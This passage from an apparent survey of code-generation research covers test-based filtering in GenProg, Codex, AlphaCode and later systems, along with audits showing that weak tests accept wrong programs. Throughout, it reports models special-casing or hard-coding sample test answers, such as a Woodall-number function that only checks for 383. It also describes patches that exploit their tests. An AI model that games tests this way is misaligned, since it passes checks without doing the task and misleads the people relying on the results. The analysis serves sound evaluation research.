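In the deleted-file case, it is fair to say that GenProg's programs evolved to exploit their tests, but the evidence from the 105 bugs is less clear. As Qi and colleagues point out, the unpatched program failed only one test for most of these bugs, which left the search almost no intermediate scores to guide it. Under these conditions evolution is little better than guessing. RSRepair, which uses random search, reportedly found its patches faster, though it also overfitted.

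Much of the overfitting on this benchmark may therefore have come from the stopping rule, which accepted the first variant that passed. That rule works like filtering, so wherever wrong programs that pass are easier to reach than correct ones, a repair tool will usually return a wrong one. This can happen without a language model, a gradient, or access to the tests' contents. GenProg also starts afresh with every bug. A deletion that succeeded on one program doesn't make deletions more likely on the next, so these experiments can't show what happens when a system retains behavior that scored well.

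### Plausible patches in current repair research

Repair researchers no longer treat a passing patch as a finished repair. Since the audit by Qi and colleagues, they have commonly compared each plausible patch with the fix a human developer wrote, and reported plausible and correct patches separately. ISSTA, a software testing conference, held a plenary "most influential paper" talk on the audit in June 2025.

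Ye and colleagues automated part of that comparison. They generated about 4.5 million random tests, took the expected outputs from the human fixes, and ran the tests on 638 patches from 14 tools. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that earlier analysts had called overfitting, and wrongly rejected 6 of the 257 correct ones. The method is useful for comparing tools, but it needs a human fix, which someone with a new bug doesn't have.

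For that situation, researchers train classifiers to judge a patch from its code. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, still describe overfitting patches as a key concern of the field. Their classifier is meant to filter a repair tool's candidate patches before a developer reads them. They first trained a language model on pairs of code snippets that look different but do the same thing, so that superficial differences such as variable names would affect it less. They then trained it on 2,274 plausible patches from more than 30 tools, each labelled correct or overfitting. It classified 88% of these Defects4J patches correctly. With that error rate, a developer still has to read the patches it lets through.

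## Codex and AlphaCode: sampling many programs and keeping those that pass the examples

GenProg looked for a passing program by changing a broken one. Codex (2021) and AlphaCode (2022) used a language model to write each program from scratch, ran it on the sample tests and discarded it if it failed. In Python, this filter is a short loop:

```python
def filtered_samples(model, statement, sample_tests, n):
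    kept = []
    for _ in range(n):
        program = model.write(statement)
        if all(run(program, x) == y for x, y in sample_tests):
            kept.append(program)
    return kept
```

Sampling programs and keeping those that pass the examples does not change the model, unlike reinforcement learning on test results. A failed program has no effect on the next one, so the model is as likely to write a wrong program on the last sample as on the first.

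Nor does filtering change the ratio of wrong to correct programs among those that pass.

Filtering helps more when fewer programs pass the sample tests. If a is again the share of samples that are correct and f the share that are wrong but pass, filtering raises the correct share from a to a/(a + f), which is an increase by a factor of 1/(a + f). If one program in a hundred passes, the correct share rises a hundredfold, but if half of all programs pass, it only doubles.

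### Codex on APPS

Codex is a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues tested its largest version, with 12 billion parameters, on APPS, a collection of coding problems by Hendrycks and colleagues. They hadn't trained Codex on APPS, so they added one worked example to each prompt to show the expected format.

The Codex researchers drew 1,000 programs for each problem and kept those that passed three sample tests. They computed pass@k on the remaining programs and called the result *filtered pass@k*. Filtered pass@1 is the chance that a program picked at random from those remaining passes the deciding tests, averaged over all problems.

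| Programs judged per problem | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unfiltered | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 100, unfiltered | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| 1 that passed the sample tests | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| 5 that passed the sample tests | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| All 1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

With one program that had passed the sample tests, Codex solved 22.78% of introductory problems. This was more than it solved with 100 unfiltered programs and close to the 25.02% it solved with all 1,000. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that, on the introductory problems Codex solved at least once, an average of 91% of the programs that passed the sample tests also passed the deciding tests. The same calculation gives 71% for interview problems and 94% for competition problems.

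The share of all surviving programs that were correct could be lower than 91%. Codex never solved 75% of the introductory problems, and any program that passed the sample tests on one of those was wrong. These problems count as zero in both scores, so they don't widen the gap between the two scores. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the unsolved problems had surviving programs.

The tests that decided the scores were also weak. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found wrong programs among those that APPS accepted, and a later audit by AlphaCode's developers found many more. A wrong program that passes both the sample tests and the deciding tests counts as a success in both scores, so it doesn't add to the gap between them. If the three sample tests had also decided the scores, the gap would have been zero no matter how many wrong programs passed.

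Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, their collection of 164 short Python exercises. A version trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of the exercises with one sample. When they drew 100 samples per exercise and picked one that passed the unit tests, it solved 77.5%. But they used the same tests to select the program and to score it, so no selected program could fail. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token (roughly, per word fragment), which requires no tests, the model solved 44.5%.

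In the APPS comparison, Chen and colleagues used the same sampling temperature, a setting for how varied the programs are, for every row of the table. They note that a lower temperature could have improved the score for a single unfiltered program, so the gain from filtering is somewhat overstated. They also write that APPS problems come with three examples, but Li and colleagues found some with only one or two, where the filter would have been weaker, and some with none, where it would have been absent.

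Sample inputs are usually small, so filtering doesn't reliably remove slow programs. On interview problems, the solve rate for all 1,000 samples rises from 3.70% to 7.94% if programs count as correct when they fail tests only by exceeding the three-second limit.

### From a million programs to ten submissions

Li and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaCode for contest problems, which are much harder than the exercises in HumanEval. A contestant who submitted a thousand programs would be heavily penalized, so the researchers allowed AlphaCode ten submissions per problem. Their measure, 10@k, is the share of problems AlphaCode solves with ten submissions chosen from k sampled programs.

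AlphaCode was trained first on code from GitHub and then on human submissions to more than 13,000 contest problems.

1. The model receives the whole problem statement, including the sample tests. A header gives a difficulty rating, topic tags, a programming language and the words "CORRECT SOLUTION". AlphaCode picks the rating and tags at random for each sample to make the programs more varied.
2. The model writes up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++.
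3. AlphaCode runs them on the sample tests and discards those that fail.
4. A second model reads the statement and invents new test inputs.
5. AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and puts programs with the same outputs into one cluster.
6. It submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until it has made ten submissions. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it returns to the largest and takes another program.

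Filtering removed more than 99% of the samples. For the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, an average of 0.73% passed the sample tests, or about 7,300 in a million. The pass rate varied widely between problems. Only about a third of the problems had a pass rate clearly above zero, and on some, tens of thousands of samples passed. On roughly 10% of problems, no sample passed. For the largest model, that was about 9 of the 117 problems in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose settings.

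Many wrong programs can pass the sample tests. With a million samples, the largest model found at least one passing program for 92% of the validation problems, but AlphaCode solved only 34.2% of them. On more than half of the problems, AlphaCode had programs that passed the sample tests but submitted no correct one. For some of these problems, the model had written no correct program. For others, it had written one that AlphaCode failed to pick, since Li and colleagues also report a large gap between AlphaCode's solve rate and what perfect selection from the same samples would have achieved.

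They also simulated AlphaCode's participation in ten Codeforces contests. On average, it ranked within the top 54.3% of participants and made 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. In two further runs, they lifted the limit of ten submissions per problem, and the average rose to 28.8. In one of these runs, Codeforces rejected 359 programs for an easy problem before accepting one. All 359 had passed the filter, though some may have been too slow rather than wrong.

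Filtering can also discard correct programs. Some problems accept several answers, such as any pair of numbers with a given property, and a correct program may print a different pair from the one in the sample. Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems accepted several answers. For the Codeforces contests, they replaced the sample answers to these problems with the ones that human solutions gave most often, which a live contestant couldn't have done. The change affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved, and they acknowledge that it gave the system a slight advantage.

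### Why clustering helps, and when it would not

The repair researchers who generated extra tests needed an expected output for each new input, and often had only a buggy program to produce it. Clustering doesn't need expected outputs because it only checks whether programs produce the same outputs as one another.

If each valid input has only one right answer, correct programs must all give the same outputs on those inputs, while wrong programs can differ in many ways. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why choosing from the largest clusters first worked best.

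Suppose a model writes a million programs for Backspace and 7,300 pass the sample test. Of these, 300 are correct and 3,000 apply the suffix rule. The other 4,000 contain various errors, with at most 100 programs sharing any one error. The invented inputs include abc with a, for which the correct programs print YES and the suffix programs print NO.

| How the ten programs are chosen | Chance that at least one is correct |
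|---|---|
| At random from the million | 0.3% |
| At random from the 7,300 that passed | 34% |
| One per cluster, largest first | certain, on the second submission |

The suffix rule has the largest cluster, so AlphaCode submits it first and a correct program second. The 3,000 copies of the suffix program use only one submission. The other incorrect programs don't delay the correct one, because their clusters are smaller.

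Clustering therefore helps against rare mistakes but not common ones. If ten different mistakes each appeared in 500 programs, AlphaCode would submit one program with each mistake and never reach the 300 correct programs. Picking at random from all the survivors would do better. AlphaCode learned from Codeforces submissions, and human contestants do share mistakes. The Codeforces user who complained about hacks described a wrong solution with about fifteen copies in one room.

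How well clustering works also depends on the invented inputs. If t were a suffix of s in every one, as in the first four pairs of the Backspace hidden test, the suffix programs and the correct ones would form one cluster of 3,300, and a program picked from it would be correct only 9% of the time. The inputs may break the rules of the problem, since nothing checks them. Correct programs can behave differently on an invalid input, which would split them into several smaller clusters.

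Programs that special-case the sample tests may behave alike. Every program that simply prints the Backspace sample output gives the same four answers on any input, so these programs all fall into the same cluster. Look-up programs that return NO for unknown inputs also agree on new inputs. Clustering wouldn't rule out either type, but it would normally limit each to one of the ten submissions.

The measured gains from clustering were modest. At 100,000 samples per problem, clustering raised the largest model's solve rate from 28.2% to 31.8% on the 117 validation problems, or about four more problems solved, and from 27.7% to 29.6% on the separate test set of 165 problems, or about three more. Li and colleagues trained only one model of this size, so they couldn't measure how much these figures would vary between training runs.

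### Did AlphaCode special-case the sample tests?

AlphaCode's model read the sample tests as part of each problem statement, so it could have copied the expected answers into its programs. Li and colleagues do not report how many programs special-cased the sample tests, in the main text or the appendices. There are good reasons to think such programs were rare, but none of them is a measurement.

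The first is in the training data. The model learned to imitate programs that people had submitted to contests, and few contestants can have expected a special-cased program to pass the hidden tests. The researchers also removed submissions that passed less than a tenth of a problem's tests. The training problems had on average two sample tests and about fifteen hidden ones. For a problem of that size, this filter would remove a program that printed one sample output and passed no other test, but it would keep a look-up program that covered both sample tests.

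Test results entered AlphaCode's training as labels on human-written programs. Most of the C++ submissions in the training set were incorrect, and during training a header marked each one as "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION". The model was also trained to predict whether a submission was correct. If a special-cased program stayed in the training set but failed the hidden tests, it would have had the "incorrect" label. When AlphaCode wrote its own programs, the header was always set to "CORRECT SOLUTION".

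The model also received no reward when its own programs passed tests. This needs some explanation, because Li and colleagues describe part of the training, a method called GOLD, as an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. "Offline" means that the model learns from a fixed collection of examples, here the human submissions, and not from programs it writes during training. Ordinary training gives every token of a human program equal weight. GOLD gives more weight to tokens that the model already considers likely. If P is the probability that the model gives to a token, the weight in AlphaCode's version is

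**weight = max(√P, 0.05)**

A token with a probability of 64% gets a weight of 0.8, while one with a probability of 0.01% gets the minimum of 0.05, a sixteenth as much. The weighting is meant to make the model concentrate on some way of solving each problem instead of learning to reproduce every way that people have tried. The formula doesn't use test results. If the weighting affected special-casing at all, it probably made special-casing rarer, because tokens the model rates as unlikely count for less.

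In an experiment reported in the appendices, Li and colleagues put "INCORRECT SOLUTION" in the header when generating programs. The share of problems with at least one correct program among all the samples didn't fall, but the share that AlphaCode solved with ten submissions did. They infer that the model may have written more programs that pass the sample tests and fail the hidden ones, which would make the correct ones harder to pick out. The header may therefore have increased overfitting, but the experiment doesn't distinguish special-casing from ordinary mistakes such as the suffix rule.

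Other experiments suggest that the model relied mainly on the English text. The problem Cherry can be simplified to finding the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list. With this wording, 17.1% of samples from a smaller model were correct. When the researchers replaced the product with an undefined function, this fell to 0.03%, although the statement still included worked examples.

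The examples did help, however. Removing them from the problem statements lowered the smaller model's solve rate from 13.75% to 10.42%. Special-casing can't explain the difference, because the solve rate includes only programs that pass the hidden tests. The examples may have clarified the task or the format, or the model may have done worse without them because it had always seen them in training.

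Even rare special-casing could matter after filtering, because a program that special-cases all the sample tests always passes them. If one sample in 10,000 did so, a million samples would contain 100 such programs. They would be only about 1.4% of the 7,300 programs that pass on average, but they could be most of the passing programs on a hard problem, where almost nothing else passes. Larger models found passing programs for more problems (92% for the largest, against 82% for the smallest), which could reflect better programming, more special-casing, or both.

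In the Codeforces trials, Li and colleagues didn't submit programs that were obviously wrong on a quick reading, and counted them as rejected. They don't say what was wrong with these programs. Some may have just printed the sample output, which would certainly qualify, but so would many other mistakes.

### AlphaCode 2 and unusually thorough sample tests

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that used the same basic method with a much stronger language model, Gemini Pro. The developers trained the model with GOLD in two rounds, first on about 30 million human-written programs for about 15,000 problems, then for a few steps on a different, higher-quality dataset. AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million C++ programs per problem.

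Filtering removed about 95% of AlphaCode 2's programs and left an average of 50,000 per problem, roughly seven times as many as for AlphaCode. The two systems were tested on different problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a stronger model leaves more programs for the later steps to sort through. AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest clusters, and a second Gemini Pro model, trained to estimate the probability that a program is correct, picked the best program from each. This scoring model takes the code itself as input, which filtering and clustering don't use, so it might, for instance, detect a stored answer. The developers don't report how much it contributed.

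AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. With about 100 samples per problem, it matched what AlphaCode achieved with a million. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the system still "relies heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad code samples".

One of the problems AlphaCode 2 solved was far harder than the rest, and an outside researcher suspected that the model had seen the solution in training. A member of the AlphaCode 2 team replied that their checks had found no sign of this. He said that the model rarely got the problem right, and that the correct programs had all come from one small cluster. He hypothesized that the problem's public test was unusually thorough, so that a program could hardly produce the expected output without solving the problem. The outside researcher also pointed to a fairly easy problem that AlphaCode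 2 never solved despite many attempts. He expected the system to do much worse when the sample tests were uninformative.

Backspace and Cherry show how much sample tests can differ. If a million programs guessed YES or NO at random, about 62,500 would pass the Backspace sample. One of the expected answers in the Cherry sample is 381274500335, which a program is unlikely to print by luck. To pass, it must either find the right two values and multiply them or contain the answer. A thorough sample test is therefore a good defence against guesses and ordinary mistakes, but not against programs that special-case the sample inputs. AlphaCode 2 could rely on such tests only as long as its model seldom copied the answers into its programs.

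The method is still in use. In 2025, researchers used it to bring OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on that year's IOI problems. They generated a large pool of programs, filtered them, clustered them by behaviour and ranked the clusters in a tournament. They then submitted programs within the limits that apply to human contestants.

### Davis's objection

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, called the system an astonishing accomplishment but argued that its success depended completely on the supplied examples. He estimated that AlphaCode would solve about a hundredth as many problems without them, and argued that human contestants could mostly manage with a little more work.

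Davis gives no calculation, but the formula for the gain from filtering gives a similar number. On average, 0.73% of the largest model's samples passed the sample tests, rising to 1.47% on problems that it solved. The reciprocals are 137 and 68, so filtering made a single submission very roughly a hundred times as likely to be correct. Codex's gains on APPS vary more widely. For one submission, filtering multiplied the solve rate by about 5.5 on introductory problems and about 150 on competition problems.

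With ten submissions the loss would be smaller, at least on easier problems. If 17.1% of samples are correct, as with the simplified version of Cherry, ten unfiltered samples will include a correct one about 85% of the time. Filtering could raise that rate to at most 100%, which is far less than a hundredfold improvement. Filtering matters most on problems where correct programs are very rare, which were the problems for which AlphaCode needed a million samples.

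Li and colleagues' results on APPS fit Davis's estimate poorly. A version of AlphaCode with one billion parameters solved 17.67% of the introductory problems with five unfiltered programs. It solved 14.36% with five programs filtered from 1,000 samples, and 20.36% with five filtered from 50,000. The paper does not explain the drop at 1,000 samples. These figures show no hundredfold gain, but they are weak evidence either way because APPS often accepts wrong programs.

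Davis also expected the number of samples to grow exponentially with the length of the program. He reasoned that if a 20-line program takes a million samples, a 200-line program might take 10^60, but he said only an experiment could settle it. Such growth is plausible for a fixed model, because a program that is nearly right gets no credit on the sample tests. But AlphaCode 2 matched AlphaCode with a ten-thousandth of the samples, so the number needed depends heavily on the model.

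DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes filtering and the steps after it as a replacement for a contestant's trial and error. The comparison is fair in that contestants are given the same sample tests and use them too. But a contestant whose program fails can look at the wrong output and correct the mistake, while AlphaCode discards the program and learns nothing from it.

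In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that AlphaCode works only in an artificial setting where a full problem statement and examples are always available, but he was still impressed. His view is compatible with Davis's objection, which is more about where the method can be used than whether the achievement was real.

Outside contests, example tests are often missing. Chen and colleagues mention a programmer who uses Codex to complete code while typing. The programmer wants one suggestion and has usually written no tests that could filter the samples. The model can then only offer its most probable program, which is why Chen and colleagues chose samples by log-probability.

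## How many accepted programs were wrong

The solve rates reported for Codex and AlphaCode count every program that passes the deciding tests as correct. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups of researchers checked how many accepted programs were wrong, either by reading them or by running them on better tests. They sampled programs from fixed models, so their figures show how many wrong programs weak tests accept when test results are not used as a training reward.

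### One accepted program from each of 50 problems

From each dataset, Li and colleagues, who developed AlphaCode, took 50 random problems that their one-billion-parameter model had solved according to the tests, and checked one accepted program for each by hand. They did this twice for CodeContests, the dataset they had built for AlphaCode, once with the tests they had collected and once after adding new ones.

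| Dataset | Programs sampled per problem | Average tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 200 | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with new tests | 1,000,000 | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

APPS had more tests per problem on average than HumanEval, but twice the rate of wrong programs among those accepted. Li and colleagues point out that some problems can have very few tests even when the average is high, and that several tests may check much the same thing. APPS problems are also harder, which tends to raise the rate.

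The original CodeContests tests were incomplete because Codeforces doesn't display tests in full if they are longer than about 400 characters. The 62% is therefore weak evidence about Codeforces' own judging, which used the complete tests when AlphaCode's developers submitted programs to the website.

With the new tests in CodeContests, 2 of 50 accepted programs were wrong, compared with 31 of 50 before, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. But samples of 50 are too small to give precise rates. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 14% for CodeContests with the new tests, and 18% to 45% for HumanEval. The samples are also too small to show whether the tests in APPS were better or worse than the original tests in CodeContests.

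The rates also depend on how the programs were chosen. Suppose a model writes 200 programs for each of two problems. On the easy one, 180 pass and all are correct. On the hard one, 2 pass and both are wrong. Picking one accepted program per problem, as Li and colleagues did, gives a rate of 50%, although only 2 of the 182 accepted programs (1.1%) are wrong. Their figure for APPS therefore doesn't mean that 60% of all accepted programs were wrong, or that the model failed to solve 60% of the problems counted as solved, because it may have written a correct program that wasn't picked.

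### New tests from old ones

Li and colleagues made the new tests by mutating existing inputs, or changing them slightly at random. They raised or lowered whole numbers, swapped or replaced letters in strings, and flipped bits in binary inputs. To get the expected output, they ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem, and fell short of 200 on 6.3% of problems.

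A single mutation can expose the suffix program for Backspace. Changing the last letter of ababa to c turns the first sample pair, ababa and ba, into ababc and ba. The typist can still produce ba by ignoring the first letter, typing b, a and b, and pressing Backspace instead of c, so correct programs print YES. The suffix program prints NO because ababc doesn't end in ba. The look-up program also fails because it has no stored answer for this pair.

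Mutation can also produce invalid inputs. If the number on the first line of the sample is raised from 4 to 5, the input should contain five pairs but still has only four. Some correct programs would crash on this input, while others might read two empty strings and print an answer. The 30 solutions would then produce different results, and the researchers would discard the input.

They also kept problems in the validation and test sets only if at least five hidden or generated tests remained, with at least two different outputs among them. If every expected output is YES, a program that always prints YES passes however many tests there are. Requiring two different outputs prevents this, though a program can still pass by guessing correctly.

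The new tests were less effective at catching slow programs, probably because a mutated short input is still short. Of the 50 programs that Li and colleagues examined afterwards, 21 gave the right answers but were too slow for the problem's time limits.

### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added tests to HumanEval on a larger scale. Its tool, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs to generate difficult new ones. It then mutates these inputs according to their type and discards any that break the problem's stated conditions. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

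One program that the old tests had accepted was ChatGPT's answer to a problem that asks for the elements shared by two lists, sorted and without duplicates. In shortened form, it works like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line sorts the shared elements, but the third turns them back into a set, which doesn't keep their order. In the standard version of Python, 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out of a set in order, so the program passes a test with those numbers. But 1, 6 and 8 come out as 8, 1, 6. EvalPlus added a test with these three numbers.

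Liu and colleagues ran programs from 26 models on the extended tests, called HumanEval+. The largest fall in pass@k for any model was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. For k = 1, the relative fall equals the share of all previously passing programs that the new tests reject. With larger k, the fall can be much greater. In the example with two problems, removing the wrong programs lowers pass@1 only from 45.5% to 45%, but pass@200 from 100% to 50%.

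The rankings changed as well. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests but beat it on the new ones. Weak tests can therefore make even comparisons between models unreliable.

An earlier and much smaller check gave a lower rate. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a collection of 974 basic Python problems with three tests each, and added harder tests for 50 of them. The largest model had passed the normal tests on 33 of the 50, and on 29 of those at least one of its programs also passed the harder tests. So about 12% of the problems counted as solved were not solved. This rate should be lower than one based on a single program per problem, since one good program among 80 samples was enough for a problem to count as solved.

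Added tests can also wrongly reject programs. Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, and the problem statements often don't specify what a program should do with unusual inputs. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) judged the original HumanEval tests too weak and the EvalPlus tests too strict. In their study, they counted a program as correct if it passed all the original tests and at least 95% of the added ones.

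### Sampling until something passes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that imperfect tests limit how closely a weak model can match a strong one by trying again until a program passes, because more attempts don't change the share of passing programs that are wrong.

Suppose 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, averaged over problems, and a strong model is right 87% of the time on its first attempt. With unlimited attempts, the weak model eventually returns a passing program for every problem, but only 80% of those programs are correct. It can't match the strong model without better tests or another way to choose among passing programs.

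Stroebl and colleagues tested whether real models are in this position by using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept programs and the extended EvalPlus tests to judge them. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. Passing programs from the weaker models were wrong so often that some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they generated.

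Most of the wrong programs that were accepted came from programming problems with poor tests, but such problems were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

The researchers excluded some problems because the extended tests were faulty. On 28 MBPP problems, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was an error in how the test software compared large numbers. If the researchers had kept these problems, they would have counted all those programs as false positives.

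They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program scored zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though computing time didn't affect the score, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough. With a penalty of 4 points, it was at most five for all four models they compared, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

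This is consistent with the claim that the wrong share stays the same, because that claim holds for each problem, while the mix of problems changes. Suppose that on 50 easy problems, half of all programs are correct and the rest fail the tests. On 50 hard problems, 0.1% of programs are correct and 1% are wrong but pass. A system returns the first program that passes, if there is one.

| Attempts allowed | Correct programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Wrong share | Score with a penalty of 4 |
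|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 0.5 | 2% | 23 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 2.0 | 4% | 39 |
| 10 | 50.4 | 4.8 | 9% | 31 |
| 100 | 53.0 | 30.4 | 36% | −69 |

After about four attempts, the system has solved nearly all the easy problems. Further attempts go to the hard ones, where ten of every eleven programs that pass the tests are wrong. The solve rate measured by the tests climbs to 83%, but the true rate is 53%.

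The number of attempts worth making varies between models. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The right penalty for wrong programs is also a matter of judgement, and without a penalty, extra attempts never lower the expected number of correct programs. The ceiling also does not apply to methods that compare passing programs with one another, such as AlphaCode's clustering.

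### Flaky tests and invalid inputs

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) argue for more sampling. In one of their datasets, SWE-bench Lite, a model must fix reported problems in real software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best published system with a single attempt solved 43%. But the same tests both selected and scored the programs, so any wrong program that passed them counted as a success.

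The researchers warn that such tests can also be faulty. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems the tests were *flaky*, meaning that the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. Even the official fix sometimes failed them. Two of the problems involved Python sets, as in ChatGPT's program above. The official fixes put the items in order, but some of the model's programs didn't, and these passed only on lucky runs. Repeated sampling makes a lucky pass more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 attempts will. Brown and colleagues found similar overall results after removing the problems with flaky tests.

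They also found a problem with the way AlphaCode's developers had made new tests. CodeContests comes with human solutions labelled correct, but on 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, at least one of these failed the tests. Some problems allow several answers, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, mutation had produced an input that the problem statement rules out, such as a zero where the number must be positive. Checking that 30 solutions agree doesn't always catch this, because all 30 may give the same output for an invalid input. The improved tests let fewer wrong programs through, but sampling many times from a model on these problems may amount to searching for a program with the quirks that the tests require.

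### What near-misses look like

Gu and colleagues studied "counterfeits", incorrect programs that look plausible. A counterfeit must be written by a model at an ordinary sampling temperature and pass a weak check. For HumanEval, passing 10% of the EvalPlus tests was enough. Many counterfeits would therefore fail the sample tests and are not false positives, but they still show what kinds of mistakes models make.

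Most of the errors fell into three broad groups: mistakes in the algorithm or its implementation, details of the problem statement that the program misread or ignored, and special inputs that it didn't handle. In one problem, a program must find every whole number up to n whose square can be cut into pieces that add up to the number itself, then add up the squares of those numbers. For example, 36 counts because 36² is 1296, and 1 + 29 + 6 = 36. The code of one counterfeit program doesn't refer to any particular test, but it stops as soon as the pieces reach the right sum, without checking whether any digits are left. It gives the right total for every n up to 36, then wrongly counts 37, because 37² is 1369 and 1 + 36 = 37, with the 9 unused.

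GPT-4 judged this program correct. On sets with equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to call counterfeits correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. In one case it detected that a program ignored capital letters but still accepted the program, on the assumption that capitals didn't matter. Running the program on the examples in the problem statement would have revealed the error, because it failed one of them.

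Current models are better at judging whether a program is correct. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs for problems from the 2026 USACO contests. On the Gold and Platinum problems, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 82% of the programs correctly, and the best model judged 91% correctly. Rejecting every program would have scored about 67%, because two thirds of them were wrong.

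Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 submissions that had passed an online judge's standard tests before other users found inputs that broke them, so these were false positives in the strict sense. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 76% as faulty and produced a valid input that broke the program in 67% of cases. The second figure is better evidence, since a model could score 100% on recognition by rejecting every program.

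### Whether anyone counted special-casing

None of the audits from 2021 to 2024 reports how many accepted programs special-cased the tests. Li and colleagues recorded only whether the programs they read were wrong or slow. EvalPlus can reject a special-cased program, but its score doesn't show why the program failed. Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives and found errors in logic, unhandled special inputs and slow code. They mention no special-casing, but ten programs are too few to rule it out. If a quarter of all false positives were special-cased, a random sample of ten would have about a 1 in 18 chance of containing none.

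Austin and colleagues come closest to a count, but they report only that their model "very occasionally" hard-coded answers from the tests in its prompt. One problem was to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, ...). The three tests required True for 383 and False for 254 and 200, and the model wrote a function that only checks whether the input is 383.

They do offer indirect evidence that hard-coding was rare. The model solved 55.2% of problems when the prompt showed only one of the three tests, compared with 58.4% when it showed all three. If the model had often copied answers from its prompt, its score should have dropped more when two tests were hidden. But this comparison can miss special-casing. For example, the Woodall program would pass both hidden tests if the visible one was the test for 383.

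Special-casing is harder to detect when sample and hidden tests overlap. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of training models to repair programs, shows that some APPS training problems have hidden tests identical to their example tests. A program that stores the sample answers will pass these problems, so no score based on the tests can distinguish it from a correct program.

### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

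Researchers still use HumanEval and MBPP, often with the extended tests. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which measures how well models revise code over several rounds of conversation, adopted the extended tests from EvalPlus because the original ones could accept wrong programs. In the versions it used, HumanEval has an average of 784 tests per problem instead of 10, and MBPP has 105 instead of 3.

Stronger models still need thorough tests. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, found that every model's score fell as tests were added, including those of reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers also keep repairing contest datasets. *CodeHacker* (2026) generates inputs meant to break wrong programs. Before trying this on 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, a successor to AlphaCode's dataset, it had to refine the software that rejects invalid inputs and the software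 that judges outputs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) builds new tests specifically for reinforcement learning.

Recent error rates can look far better than AlphaCode's because they measure something different. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that generates contest problems and tests, gives a false positive rate of 1.7% for a version without one of its test-generation methods. This is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas Li and colleagues reported the share of accepted programs that are wrong. With tests that accept 1.7% of wrong programs, about 1.7% of accepted programs are wrong if half of the model's programs are correct, but 63% are wrong if only 1% of its programs are correct.

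## CodeRL and the first language models rewarded for passing tests

The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) contrasts AlphaCode, which used test results only to filter its samples, with CodeRL, which learned from them. For *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues trained a language model at Salesforce Research so that programs it generated became more probable if they passed tests and less probable if they failed. Earlier researchers had rewarded programs, such as database queries, written in small special-purpose languages, whereas CodeRL's model wrote ordinary Python for the contest-style problems in APPS.

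The model was CodeT5, with 770 million parameters, and training had three stages.

1. CodeT5 learned to imitate human solutions to the 5,000 APPS training problems, for up to ten passes through the data.
2. It wrote programs for the same problems, and the researchers ran them on the tests. A smaller model, the *critic*, learned to predict the results.
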